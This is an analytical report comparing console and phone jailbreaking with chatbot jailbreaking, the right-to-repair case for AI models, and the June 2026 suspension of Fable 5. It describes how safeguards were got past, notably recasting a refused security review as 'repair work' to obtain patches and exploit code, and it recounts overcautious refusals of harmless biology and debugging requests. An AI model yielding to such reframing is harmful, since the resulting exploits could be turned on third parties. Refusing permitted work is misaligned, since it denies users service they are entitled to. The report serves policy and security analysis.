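The histories suggest that a device goes unhacked for longer when skilled people aren't interested in it. The GameCube had weak security but went unhacked for 12 months, which Steil attributed to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox. People resented the GameCube's lock no less than the Xbox's. There is much weaker evidence that anger at a restriction makes people break it sooner.

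### The iPhone

Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007 with no way to install other companies' apps, and tied it to particular phone networks. Steil recorded that hackers broke its protections within 11 days, to run homebrew software and remove the network lock. Hackers broke the iPad's protections in one day in 2010, probably faster because they reused what they had learned from the iPhone, not because owners were more resentful.

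Over the next few years, Apple adopted much of what jailbreakers wanted. It opened the App Store in 2008, added copy and paste in 2009, and allowed multitasking and home-screen wallpaper in 2010. It added quick access to settings in 2013 and allowed keyboards from other companies in 2014. By then, most people had fewer reasons to jailbreak a phone. In December 2018, Cydia, the main shop for jailbreak software, stopped taking payments.

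This seems to offer stronger evidence for removing the motive than either console does, but other things changed too. Apple made the iPhone much harder to hack. It began paying bounties for reported flaws in 2016 and providing special iPhones to security researchers in 2020. Private brokers offered a million dollars or more for a working attack, so people who found one had a strong reason not to give it away.

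In September 2019, a researcher published an attack that worked on every iPhone from the 4S to the X, using a flaw Apple couldn't repair. Jailbreaking hundreds of millions of phones became possible again, yet the practice doesn't seem to have regained its old popularity. That suggests that many users no longer wanted it, although inconvenience may also have discouraged them, since they needed a computer to repeat the attack whenever the phone restarted.

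Some people jailbroke their phones to avoid paying for apps, and Apple's new features did not change that motive. These people used the same jailbreaks as everyone else, and until the end of 2012 many installed copied apps with a program called Installous. If fewer hobbyists published jailbreaks after Apple added the features they wanted, pirates would have had fewer to use.

### Modders and people who jailbreak models

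Modders give many of the same reasons as the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed. Huang told the podcast Darknet Diaries that he found hacking games more fun than playing them. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, published on icode4.coffee, recounts returning to that console nearly 15 years after first studying it, largely as a test of skill. A student project hosted by Stanford University (2006) describes Xbox homebrew developers as hobbyists who usually worked in groups of no more than five and often lived far apart. These groups resemble the small, informal circle that shared early jailbreaks on Twitter.

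Recognition and work matter both to people who hack devices and to people who jailbreak language models. Hotz advertised himself by publishing Sony's key, and one early jailbreaker of language models hoped to be hired. The media scholar Hector Postigo found that some people who modify PC games also hoped for a job in the industry, while others valued the creative outlet or wanted to enjoy a game more. However, many of those modders used tools that the game companies had provided, so their motives show that people like altering things, not that restrictions provoke them.

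Members of both communities disagree among themselves about whether to warn the maker. Huang and Domke told Microsoft about the Xbox 360 flaw before publishing it, and some of Huang's readers called them traitors who had sold out. Domke replied on the bunnie studios page that no money was involved and that cooperating had let them discuss the hack openly without fear of a lawsuit. The fail0verflow group instead announced its findings to a packed hall. Pliny has done both, publishing most jailbreaks and reporting some flaws privately.

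Modders have a reason to say they wanted to run homebrew, since that sounds better in court than piracy. One commenter on Steil's post, whose story can't be checked, said they had developed a hack for piracy and added anti-piracy features only to protect themselves.

Console hacking and chatbot jailbreaking both led to a commercial trade. Steil wrote that hobbyists usually develop a console hack and companies then turn it into a product, with PSJailbreak as an exception. Similarly, criminals who sell jailbroken chatbots borrow from prompts that hobbyists publish.

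Far more people try to get past a chatbot's safeguards than modify a console. By late 2010, about a million people, just over 1% of Wii owners, had installed fail0verflow's Homebrew Channel. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 28% of regular chatbot users in Britain had tried to get past a refusal. The figures measure different things, since rewording a request is much easier than modifying a console. But the difference matters for the argument about OtherOS, because Sony might have been able to protect the PS3 by keeping a few skilled people happy, whereas an AI company could win over the best jailbreakers and still have millions of users who reword their requests.

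Modders can also say that they own the machine, but someone using a chatbot that runs on a company's computers cannot. The harm from hacking a console is mostly lost sales and cheating in online games, whereas a jailbroken model could help someone commit a serious crime.

A chatbot version of developer mode would be hard to build. Microsoft could let people run their own programs without letting them play copied games because the console can distinguish the two. An AI company can likewise relax its rules on swearing or explicit fiction without relaxing those on weapons. But to help the notary and not the thief in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the company would have to know who was asking.

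## The right-to-repair argument applied to language models

The right-to-repair movement has won laws by arguing that people should control the machines they own. Some people who jailbreak or retrain language models make a similar argument about AI. Their argument is about whether safeguards are legitimate, so a more accurate filter won't satisfy someone who thinks a model should simply obey its user.

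### The case for repair

The White House (2023) defined the right to repair as "the right to fix something you own when it breaks", either by doing the work yourself or by taking the device to an independent shop. The encyclopedia article *Right to repair* also includes maintaining and modifying a product. The difference matters for AI because jailbreakers are usually modifying models that aren't broken.

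Right-to-repair campaigners base their argument on ownership. A farmer who has bought a tractor has also paid for the software that runs its engine, so campaigners believe the manufacturer should not decide who may repair it.

They also object to depending on the maker. In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, argued that software had given companies "fresh opportunities" to limit repair (Khan (2023), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*). The investment writer Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, describes a complaint from Trimedx, a company that services medical equipment for hospitals. Trimedx said that digital locks had kept it from the software keys it needed for a repair, and that it could only pay the manufacturer's inflated price or leave the device out of use.

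Manufacturers often answer that amateur repairs are dangerous. Campaigners think this is frequently a pretext for protecting income from repairs, and a 2021 FTC report to Congress gave them some support, finding "scant evidence" for manufacturers' reasons. But a product can be hard to repair without anyone having planned it that way. Arena Magazine's *The Right to Machines' Souls* notes that the repair company iFixit gives Apple's AirPods 0 out of 10 for repairability, and that Apple defends the design as the best set of trade-offs for the user.

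The movement has won most of its laws since 2020. In 2022, New York passed the first broad American law on repairing electronics, and Minnesota and California followed in 2023. Oregon's 2024 law also restricts "parts pairing", in which a device's software rejects a replacement part that the maker hasn't approved. Laws in Colorado and Washington state took effect in January 2026, and a Texas law took effect that September. European Union countries had until the end of July 2026 to apply a directive that makes manufacturers of phones, washing machines and some other goods offer repairs at a reasonable price.

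The American laws mostly require manufacturers to supply parts, manuals and tools, and none of them entitles anyone to an unrestricted chatbot. California and Minnesota left out game consoles, whose makers worry about piracy.

### Section 1201 and its exemptions

For years, American copyright law hindered repair. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly thinking of copied films and music, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban also covers locks on the software in a phone or tractor, even if the owner doesn't want to copy anything. The section also bans making and selling tools for breaking such locks.

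The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, has long disliked this effect. In a letter to the Copyright Office, NTIA (2024) complained that companies use digital locks for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as hindering independent repair and resisting research into flaws in their products.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is interfering with lawful uses, or probably will within three years. Each exemption lasts until the next round.

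Phone owners were among the first to benefit from exemptions. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress let them unlock a phone to use it on another network. In 2010, over Apple's objections, the Librarian also let them jailbreak a phone to install lawful software that its maker hadn't approved. The unlocking exemption lapsed for newly bought phones in 2013, and more than 100,000 people petitioned the White House to restore it. Congress did so the next year and also allowed owners to have someone else do the unlocking.

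The first repair exemption came later, in 2015, and covered cars, trucks and tractors. By 2021, repair exemptions also covered boats, devices designed mainly for consumers, and medical equipment, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021). Separate jailbreaking exemptions covered phones, tablets, smart TVs, voice assistants and routers.

These exemptions protect people who break the lock, but they don't oblige a manufacturer to help, and they generally don't legalise selling a tool that would let other owners do the same. An owner who can't write software may therefore find this right difficult to use, which is one reason campaigners also wanted state laws.

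The exemptions are fairly secure once granted. In the round ending in 2027, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Opponents of the medical device exemption produced enough new evidence that its supporters must argue for it again from scratch. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

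Gayed names the medical device maker Philips and the industry body AdvaMed among the opponents. In September 2026, an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit that device makers brought against the same exemption. One AdvaMed argument that Gayed reports is that manufacturers license their servicing software and manuals separately from the machine, which is a point about business rather than patient safety. Campaigners could fairly see this as support for their suspicion about safety claims, though a company can have both a commercial motive and a real safety concern.

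### A right to repair AI

Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, extends the argument to AI in a talk that begins with farmers fighting to repair their own tractors. She proposes that everyone should be able to report problems with an AI system, install patches, or even retrain it for their own purposes.

Letting users report problems is quite different from letting them patch or retrain a model. The maker of a hosted chatbot could offer a way to report problems without giving up any control. Patching and retraining require access to the model itself, which users of open-weight models have and users of hosted ones mostly don't. Chowdhury proposes a recognised way to fix a system, which doesn't depend on jailbreaking and would give people less need for it.

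A refusal isn't obviously a fault to repair. A chatbot that refuses to write a computer virus is working as its maker intended. One that refuses to explain a common medicine because a classifier wrongly flagged the question is closer to a broken machine, and its maker would probably agree. The narrow definition of repair therefore covers mistaken refusals at most, and people who object to the rule itself need the broader claim that owners may modify what they own.

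Eric Hartford, a software developer, made that broader claim in a 2023 essay explaining how he had produced "uncensored" versions of several open-weight models. The originals had learned from examples of ChatGPT's answers and had picked up its refusals. Hartford removed the refusals from the examples and retrained the models, which then rarely refused.

Hartford granted that built-in refusals were good for general purposes because they stop a model from teaching people to make drugs and bombs. But he also wanted models without them, partly because novelists need to write about murder and torture, and because wanting to know how something dangerous works isn't a crime. His best-known reason was ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster, car and knife worked as he wanted, and he saw no reason why a model on his own machine shouldn't.

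The right-to-repair argument is persuasive about what owners may do with their own copy of a model, but much weaker about what companies must provide. A switch stops a microwave oven when someone opens the door. An owner who disables it in their own kitchen hasn't wronged the manufacturer, but that doesn't oblige the manufacturer to sell ovens without it. Repair laws sometimes require companies to supply tools for keeping a product working as sold, which is a smaller demand than supplying one without its safety features.

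### Whose values?

Hartford also complained that ChatGPT's refusals reflected American popular culture and a particular political outlook within it. He thought Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each be able to have a model that suited them. His solution was to start with a model that had no built-in refusals and let each group add its own values.

The complaint is easiest to accept when a government has shaped the refusals. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and users soon noticed that it avoided questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. The American company Perplexity retrained the model to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity's retraining was very similar to what Hartford did, and most people outside the Chinese government would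 probably regard it as an improvement.

Removing refusals doesn't make a model neutral, however, because it still reflects opinions from its training data. Perplexity also chose which subjects to retrain its model on and what a good answer looked like, and it named the model after the year of American independence. Open weights let people choose whose values to accept, which few could do if they had to train a model from scratch.

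Complaints about values also apply to some rules more than others. People of very different religions and politics disagree about sexual fiction or blasphemous jokes much more than they disagree about helping somebody spread a disease. Refusing to help spread a disease hardly imposes one culture's values on everyone else, so the argument from pluralism mostly supports looser rules on sexual fiction and blasphemous jokes.

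### The request for an AI research exemption

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an AI exemption like those for phones and tractors. It would have let people get past access controls on generative AI platforms to study biases in the models. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that the exemption would also have covered sharing the methods and results.

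The request grew into one for "trustworthiness" research, which studies harmful or undesirable outputs, including biased or sexually explicit ones. Supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers; HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with hackers who report flaws; and a group of academics. Opponents included trade groups for the entertainment industry and for app developers. The Copyright Office already had an exemption for good-faith security research, but supporters weren't confident that it covered research on, for example, a model that produced racist text, since nobody's security was at stake.

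In an August 2024 letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the many signatures on an open letter on the subject as a sign that legal uncertainty was likely to discourage research. The signatures show that researchers were worried, but they are weaker evidence of how much research had stopped.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed that trustworthy AI was important, but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she attributed the researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to section 1201. A company that runs a chatbot can suspend a researcher's account or limit how many prompts they send, and an exemption would not remove those powers. NTIA disagreed with the Register.

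The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning behind the refusal "actually good news" for researchers, because the Copyright Office made clear that common research techniques, including jailbreak prompts, don't violate section 1201 by themselves. A user with a valid account already has permission to use the service, and an unusual prompt changes what the model writes without unlocking its code. Breaking into someone else's account or tampering with the company's software could still be illegal.

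The Center runs the Hacking Policy Council, so it had a reason to present a defeat favorably. The Copyright Office's opinion also doesn't settle how a court would rule, and jailbreakers can still breach a company's terms of use or violate other computer crime laws. Some AI companies have promised not to sue good-faith researchers, but a company can choose the terms of its promise, whereas an exemption would have applied to all companies.

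Phone owners needed an exemption because copyright law forbade them to break the lock on their phones. People who type jailbreak prompts apparently don't need one, but the company owns the computer that runs the model and can stop serving them. A campaign for a right to repair hosted AI would therefore have to change contract or consumer law. Seeking a copyright exemption, as tractor owners did successfully, would achieve little.

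It is unconfirmed whether the current round has taken up AI trustworthiness research. The Copyright Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and grouped them into ten classes. Gayed lists only some of these classes, covering captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, and none of those concerns AI research. He also reports a smaller decision on AI, in which the Office concluded that an existing exemption already lets academics at nonprofit institutions break digital locks to assemble training data, which helps people who build models but not people who test whether a chatbot is safe.

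### A service or a possession

The most obvious difference between a tractor and ChatGPT is that subscribers don't own ChatGPT. Someone who jailbreaks it is using OpenAI's equipment in a way OpenAI has forbidden.

Supporters of a right to repair can reply that companies have blurred this line for years. A modern tractor depends on its maker's software, and a purchase can stop working when a service closes. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes a current petition for a copyright exemption. People had bought anime discs that came with a digital copy, then lost the copy when the streaming service Funimation shut down in 2024. The petitioner wants owners to be allowed to make a replacement from the disc. Chatbot customers can be just as dependent, since the company can change or withdraw the model they have built their work around.

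The right-to-repair argument is a good one for giving customers more protection, but not necessarily for letting them bypass safeguards. The petition about discs asks for the right to copy something the buyer still holds, not for Funimation's successor to hand over its servers. Similar rights for chatbot users might include notice before a model changes, an appeal against a mistaken ban, and an easy way to take their conversations elsewhere.

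An open-weight model is much more like the disc. The user may not own the copyright, but they have a copy, and many licences explicitly allow them to alter it. Section 1201 is unlikely to matter, because a trained refusal doesn't lock anybody out of the software. Some licences forbid particular uses, so calling the user an owner is still a simplification, though much less of one than for a hosted model.

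### Harm to other people

A botched phone repair usually leaves the person who tried it with a broken phone, whereas someone who gets a model to help with an attack may harm people who never agreed to take the risk.

Hartford answered that users are responsible for what they do with a model, as they are with a knife or a car. Society relies on this principle for most tools, and it works when the police can identify the offender and the harm is limited. It works badly for a weapon that could kill thousands, because punishment doesn't undo the deaths and may not deter an attacker who is willing to die.

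Most refused requests are far less serious than that. Some, such as the harmless biology questions that GPT-6 Astra refused in SecureBio's test, endanger nobody, so protecting third parties can't directly justify refusing them. A company can only defend these refusals by arguing that it can't stop dangerous requests without also refusing some harmless ones that look similar. That defence is plausible for biology, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a violent scene in a novel.

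Running a model at home doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who makes fake sexual images of another person seriously wrongs that person, even if they own the machine and hold a lawful copy of the model. Ownership gives them a claim against the manufacturer's interference, but it doesn't entitle them to harm other people.

### A bypass that everyone can use

A mechanic who fixes one tractor has fixed one tractor, but a jailbreak that one person publishes can work for anybody who copies it.

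Repair is less local than this suggests. iFixit exists to share repair knowledge, and when George Hotz published the PlayStation 3's root key, he gave it to pirates as well as hobbyists. To address this problem, Section 1201 treats breaking a lock separately from trading in the tools to do it. Repair campaigners dislike this separation because it leaves ordinary owners dependent on experts.

The analogy between repair and jailbreaking is weak when it comes to sharing. Few farmers can rewrite a tractor's software, so a right to repair is useful only if people who can are allowed to share their work. But a jailbreak that gets help with weapons is most dangerous when it is shared. A rule modelled on section 1201, which tolerated private attempts but restricted publication, would therefore suit AI safety better than it suits repair. Researchers would still need to publish some of their findings,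 which companies' reporting schemes don't always allow.

A company can fix a hosted model after someone publishes a jailbreak, but nobody can recall an altered open-weight model once it is published. Ownership is therefore a fairly good argument for altering a model for oneself, but a weaker one for releasing the altered version to everyone, as Hartford did. Whether a release is harmful depends mainly on what the model can do. Hartford's 2023 models were far less capable than the best open-weight models of 2026, so his release is a poor guide to how risky a similar one would be now.

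### Dangerous cars and tractors

Repair campaigners have a good reply to the argument from danger. A car with badly repaired brakes can kill a pedestrian, yet owners are allowed to repair their own brakes. Governments set safety standards, inspect vehicles and punish dangerous drivers, but they don't generally give the manufacturer a veto over repairs.

The first vehicle exemption to section 1201 followed this approach. The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed it in 2015 because owners might use it to switch off pollution controls. The Librarian of Congress granted it anyway but delayed it by a year so that regulators could prepare. Owners could then get into the software, but environmental and safety laws still applied, so switching off the pollution controls remained illegal.

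Applied to AI, the right-to-repair argument would mean punishing people for fraud, making fake sexual images or attempting to build a weapon, but leaving them free to alter the model. That seems reasonable for most subjects, because the law already forbids the harmful acts and many of them do no more damage than a dangerous car.

Governments can regulate cars this way partly because cars are easy to find. They have number plates and drive on public roads, and many places inspect them regularly. Still, EPA staff estimated in 2020 that people had removed the pollution controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over roughly a decade. A model on a private computer is much harder to find than a truck, and if someone uses it to prepare an attack, the first visible sign might be the attack itself. Governments also restrict who can obtain the most dangerous technologies, such as explosives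 and certain pathogens, rather than relying on punishment alone. People don't generally regard these restrictions as an insult to laboratory owners.

### Where the analogy fits

The right-to-repair argument works best for someone who alters an open-weight model for lawful personal use. A novelist who removes the refusals from a model on their own laptop is allowed to change that copy, and uses it privately for writing that hurts nobody. No company's service is involved, so it hardly matters whether this counts as jailbreaking. If the model were capable enough to help someone build a weapon, it would be better to intervene when deciding whether to release it, because once people have copies, a safeguard works only if every one of them chooses to keep it.

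The right-to-repair argument fits worst when someone jailbreaks a hosted model to get help with weapons. The user doesn't own the model, strangers bear the risk, and anyone who learns the method can repeat it. The company's safety reason for refusing is also much less likely to be a pretext than a printer maker's warning about cheap ink, because refusing these requests loses the company customers.

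Many ordinary complaints fall somewhere in between. When a hosted chatbot refuses a nurse's harmless question, the nurse has no ownership claim but has paid for a service that is working badly. The repair movement's most helpful argument here is its objection to depending on a single unaccountable company, which Chowdhury's reporting channel would partly address. Researchers who test hosted models want to examine a product that affects the public, so their claim is closer to the exemption for security research than to the case for repairing a tractor.

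## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026 and its aftermath

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company took both offline for almost three weeks. The government thought the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5, blocked too little, although users had already been complaining that they blocked too much.

### Release and Pliny's claim

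Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from the general public since April because they could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the company first gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. This programme, Project Glasswing, later grew to well over a hundred organisations. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public.

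Soon afterwards, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method involving several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published the model's supposed system prompt.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. A spokesperson said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, and that this is possible with nearly every language model. The spokesperson also said that the separate classifiers guarding against the worst dangers had not failed, that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information anyone could look up. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless treats the restriction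 on cyberattacks as broken.

Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "jailbreak". Trained refusals are one of Fable 5's safeguards, so talking the model out of them is a jailbreak under the broad definition that Anthropic published a few weeks later. This one doesn't seem to have been dangerous, but only Anthropic could search the model's traffic for worse answers, so outsiders can't verify its claim that it found none.

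### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 at about the same time. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researchers gave the model software with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but when they presented the task as ordinary repair work, it wrote patches. They then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the patches. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

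Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review the report. She concluded that the model had done what defenders need every day. In her view, nobody could meaningfully fix the supposed flaw, and trying would only make the model worse at defence.

Anthropic first said publicly that the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

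If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and Moussouris was working at its request. But about 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe, also said in an open letter that other models could do this kind of work. The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, though, and can't rule out that a similar rewording would have produced something more serious.

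### The export-control order

Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

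The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified "national security threat".

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

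Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

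### The government's case

The government gave several reasons, and some had little to do with the Amazon report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had itself warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. If safeguards were all that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a hole in them mattered more than a similar hole in a weaker model's safeguards. An official made roughly this point to Axios, saying that other companies' models weren't comparable threats because they hadn't passed the level Mythos had set.

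Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic. Weeks earlier, they had learned that it had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the firm off as soon as the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered a decision that part of the government already wanted.

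The administration also accused Anthropic of releasing the model despite knowing it could be jailbroken. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first refused to treat Amazon's report as a real issue. Anthropic disputed this and said the government had explicitly approved the release. It had also said openly that it expected people to find some jailbreaks. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

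In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, as where the department assesses such risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required.

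Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. According to Reuters, the department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Export rules generally cover things that leave the country, whereas a hosted model stays on American servers and foreign users only send it requests. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that open-weight models have escaped such restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The government could therefore block access to a monitored model far more easily than to an unmonitored one.

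The order did badly by Tyler's standards of fair procedure, which include a neutral decision-maker, a chance to be heard and an explanation. Anthropic received no details of the threat, and officials' private complaints mixed technical concerns with politics. One source objected that the company had hired Moussouris, an expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Another comment was that the problem might simply be attitude. The risk may still have been real, but all this makes it harder for other companies and for jailbreakers to tell which kinds of jailbreak will lead the government to intervene.

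### The safety margin

Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by explaining what its classifiers were meant to block. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk tasks that both attackers and defenders perform, low-risk tasks of the same kind, and harmless work such as debugging.

No classifier can sort requests perfectly, so Anthropic adds a safety margin by also blocking many requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company expected this to frustrate people, but thought it worthwhile because everyone could then use the model for other things.

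Because of the margin, someone who gets past the classifier may reach only material that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. The company calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said on 30 June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

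The exploit code in Amazon's report is hard to classify. Anthropic's list of restricted tasks, published in early July, includes exploit development as high-risk, and the company says it blocks the model from generating exploits automatically. Judged by the type of task, Fable 5 had done something it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor because the code exploited a simple flaw and weaker models could write it too. Officials who looked only at the task could have reached a different conclusion in good faith.

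### A stricter classifier

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

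Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. It also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.

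The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this effect correctly but was wrong that nobody could block the technique. Anthropic lists debugging among the harmless tasks that its classifiers are not intended to stop. To get the model back on the market, the company had blocked something it considered harmless, which made the model less useful to programmers. The published statements don't show whether the government insisted on this or Anthropic offered it.

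### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

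| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
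| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however easy it is to use. A jailbreak that revealed the same flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have scored higher, even though the model would have done the same thing.

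On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique that took Fable 5 offline would also have a capability gain of zero, which would have put it in the scale's lowest category. Graders may raise a score if they think the rubric underestimates the danger, for example when a jailbreak will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it. An official who agreed with Moussouris that the technique was unfixable could have used that rule to argue for a higher level.

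Measuring capability gain against existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to withdraw one model, since attackers could use another. It is less useful for tracking total danger. If all the leading models become equally good at writing exploits, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, so the jailbreak's score falls even as attackers as a group become more capable.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposed jailbreak score with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave people a common language, but many organisations used its scores to decide what to fix first, even though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A jailbreak score has a similar gap, because the same technique matters much more when the model can act on a company's live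 systems than when it only answers customers' questions.

The article also argues that AI companies shouldn't own the scale used to judge their products, and suggests that the security nonprofit OWASP own it instead. Its author helped found OWASP's competing scale, but the point is fair. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a system modelled on CVSS. Leading AI developers belong to the forum, so the system's independence is still in question.

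### Complaints and the biology update

Security professionals wrote in their open letter that Fable 5's protections were "so aggressive as to be the source of humor" on launch day. The Resilient Cyber article describes a typical experience. When its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks while researching the piece, the classifier intervened and passed him to Opus 4.8. AI researchers were also unhappy with limits on the model. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress.

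The security professionals still defended Anthropic when the government acted. This was partly self-interest, because they wanted the model back and apparently found an overcautious model much better than none. But it shows that people can resent a company's filters without turning against the company.

Biology was the most heavily restricted subject. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because its tests suggested that the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmless and dangerous biology work can look alike. Making some live vaccines, for instance, requires growing the pathogen they protect against. Anthropic said that waiting for a more accurate classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

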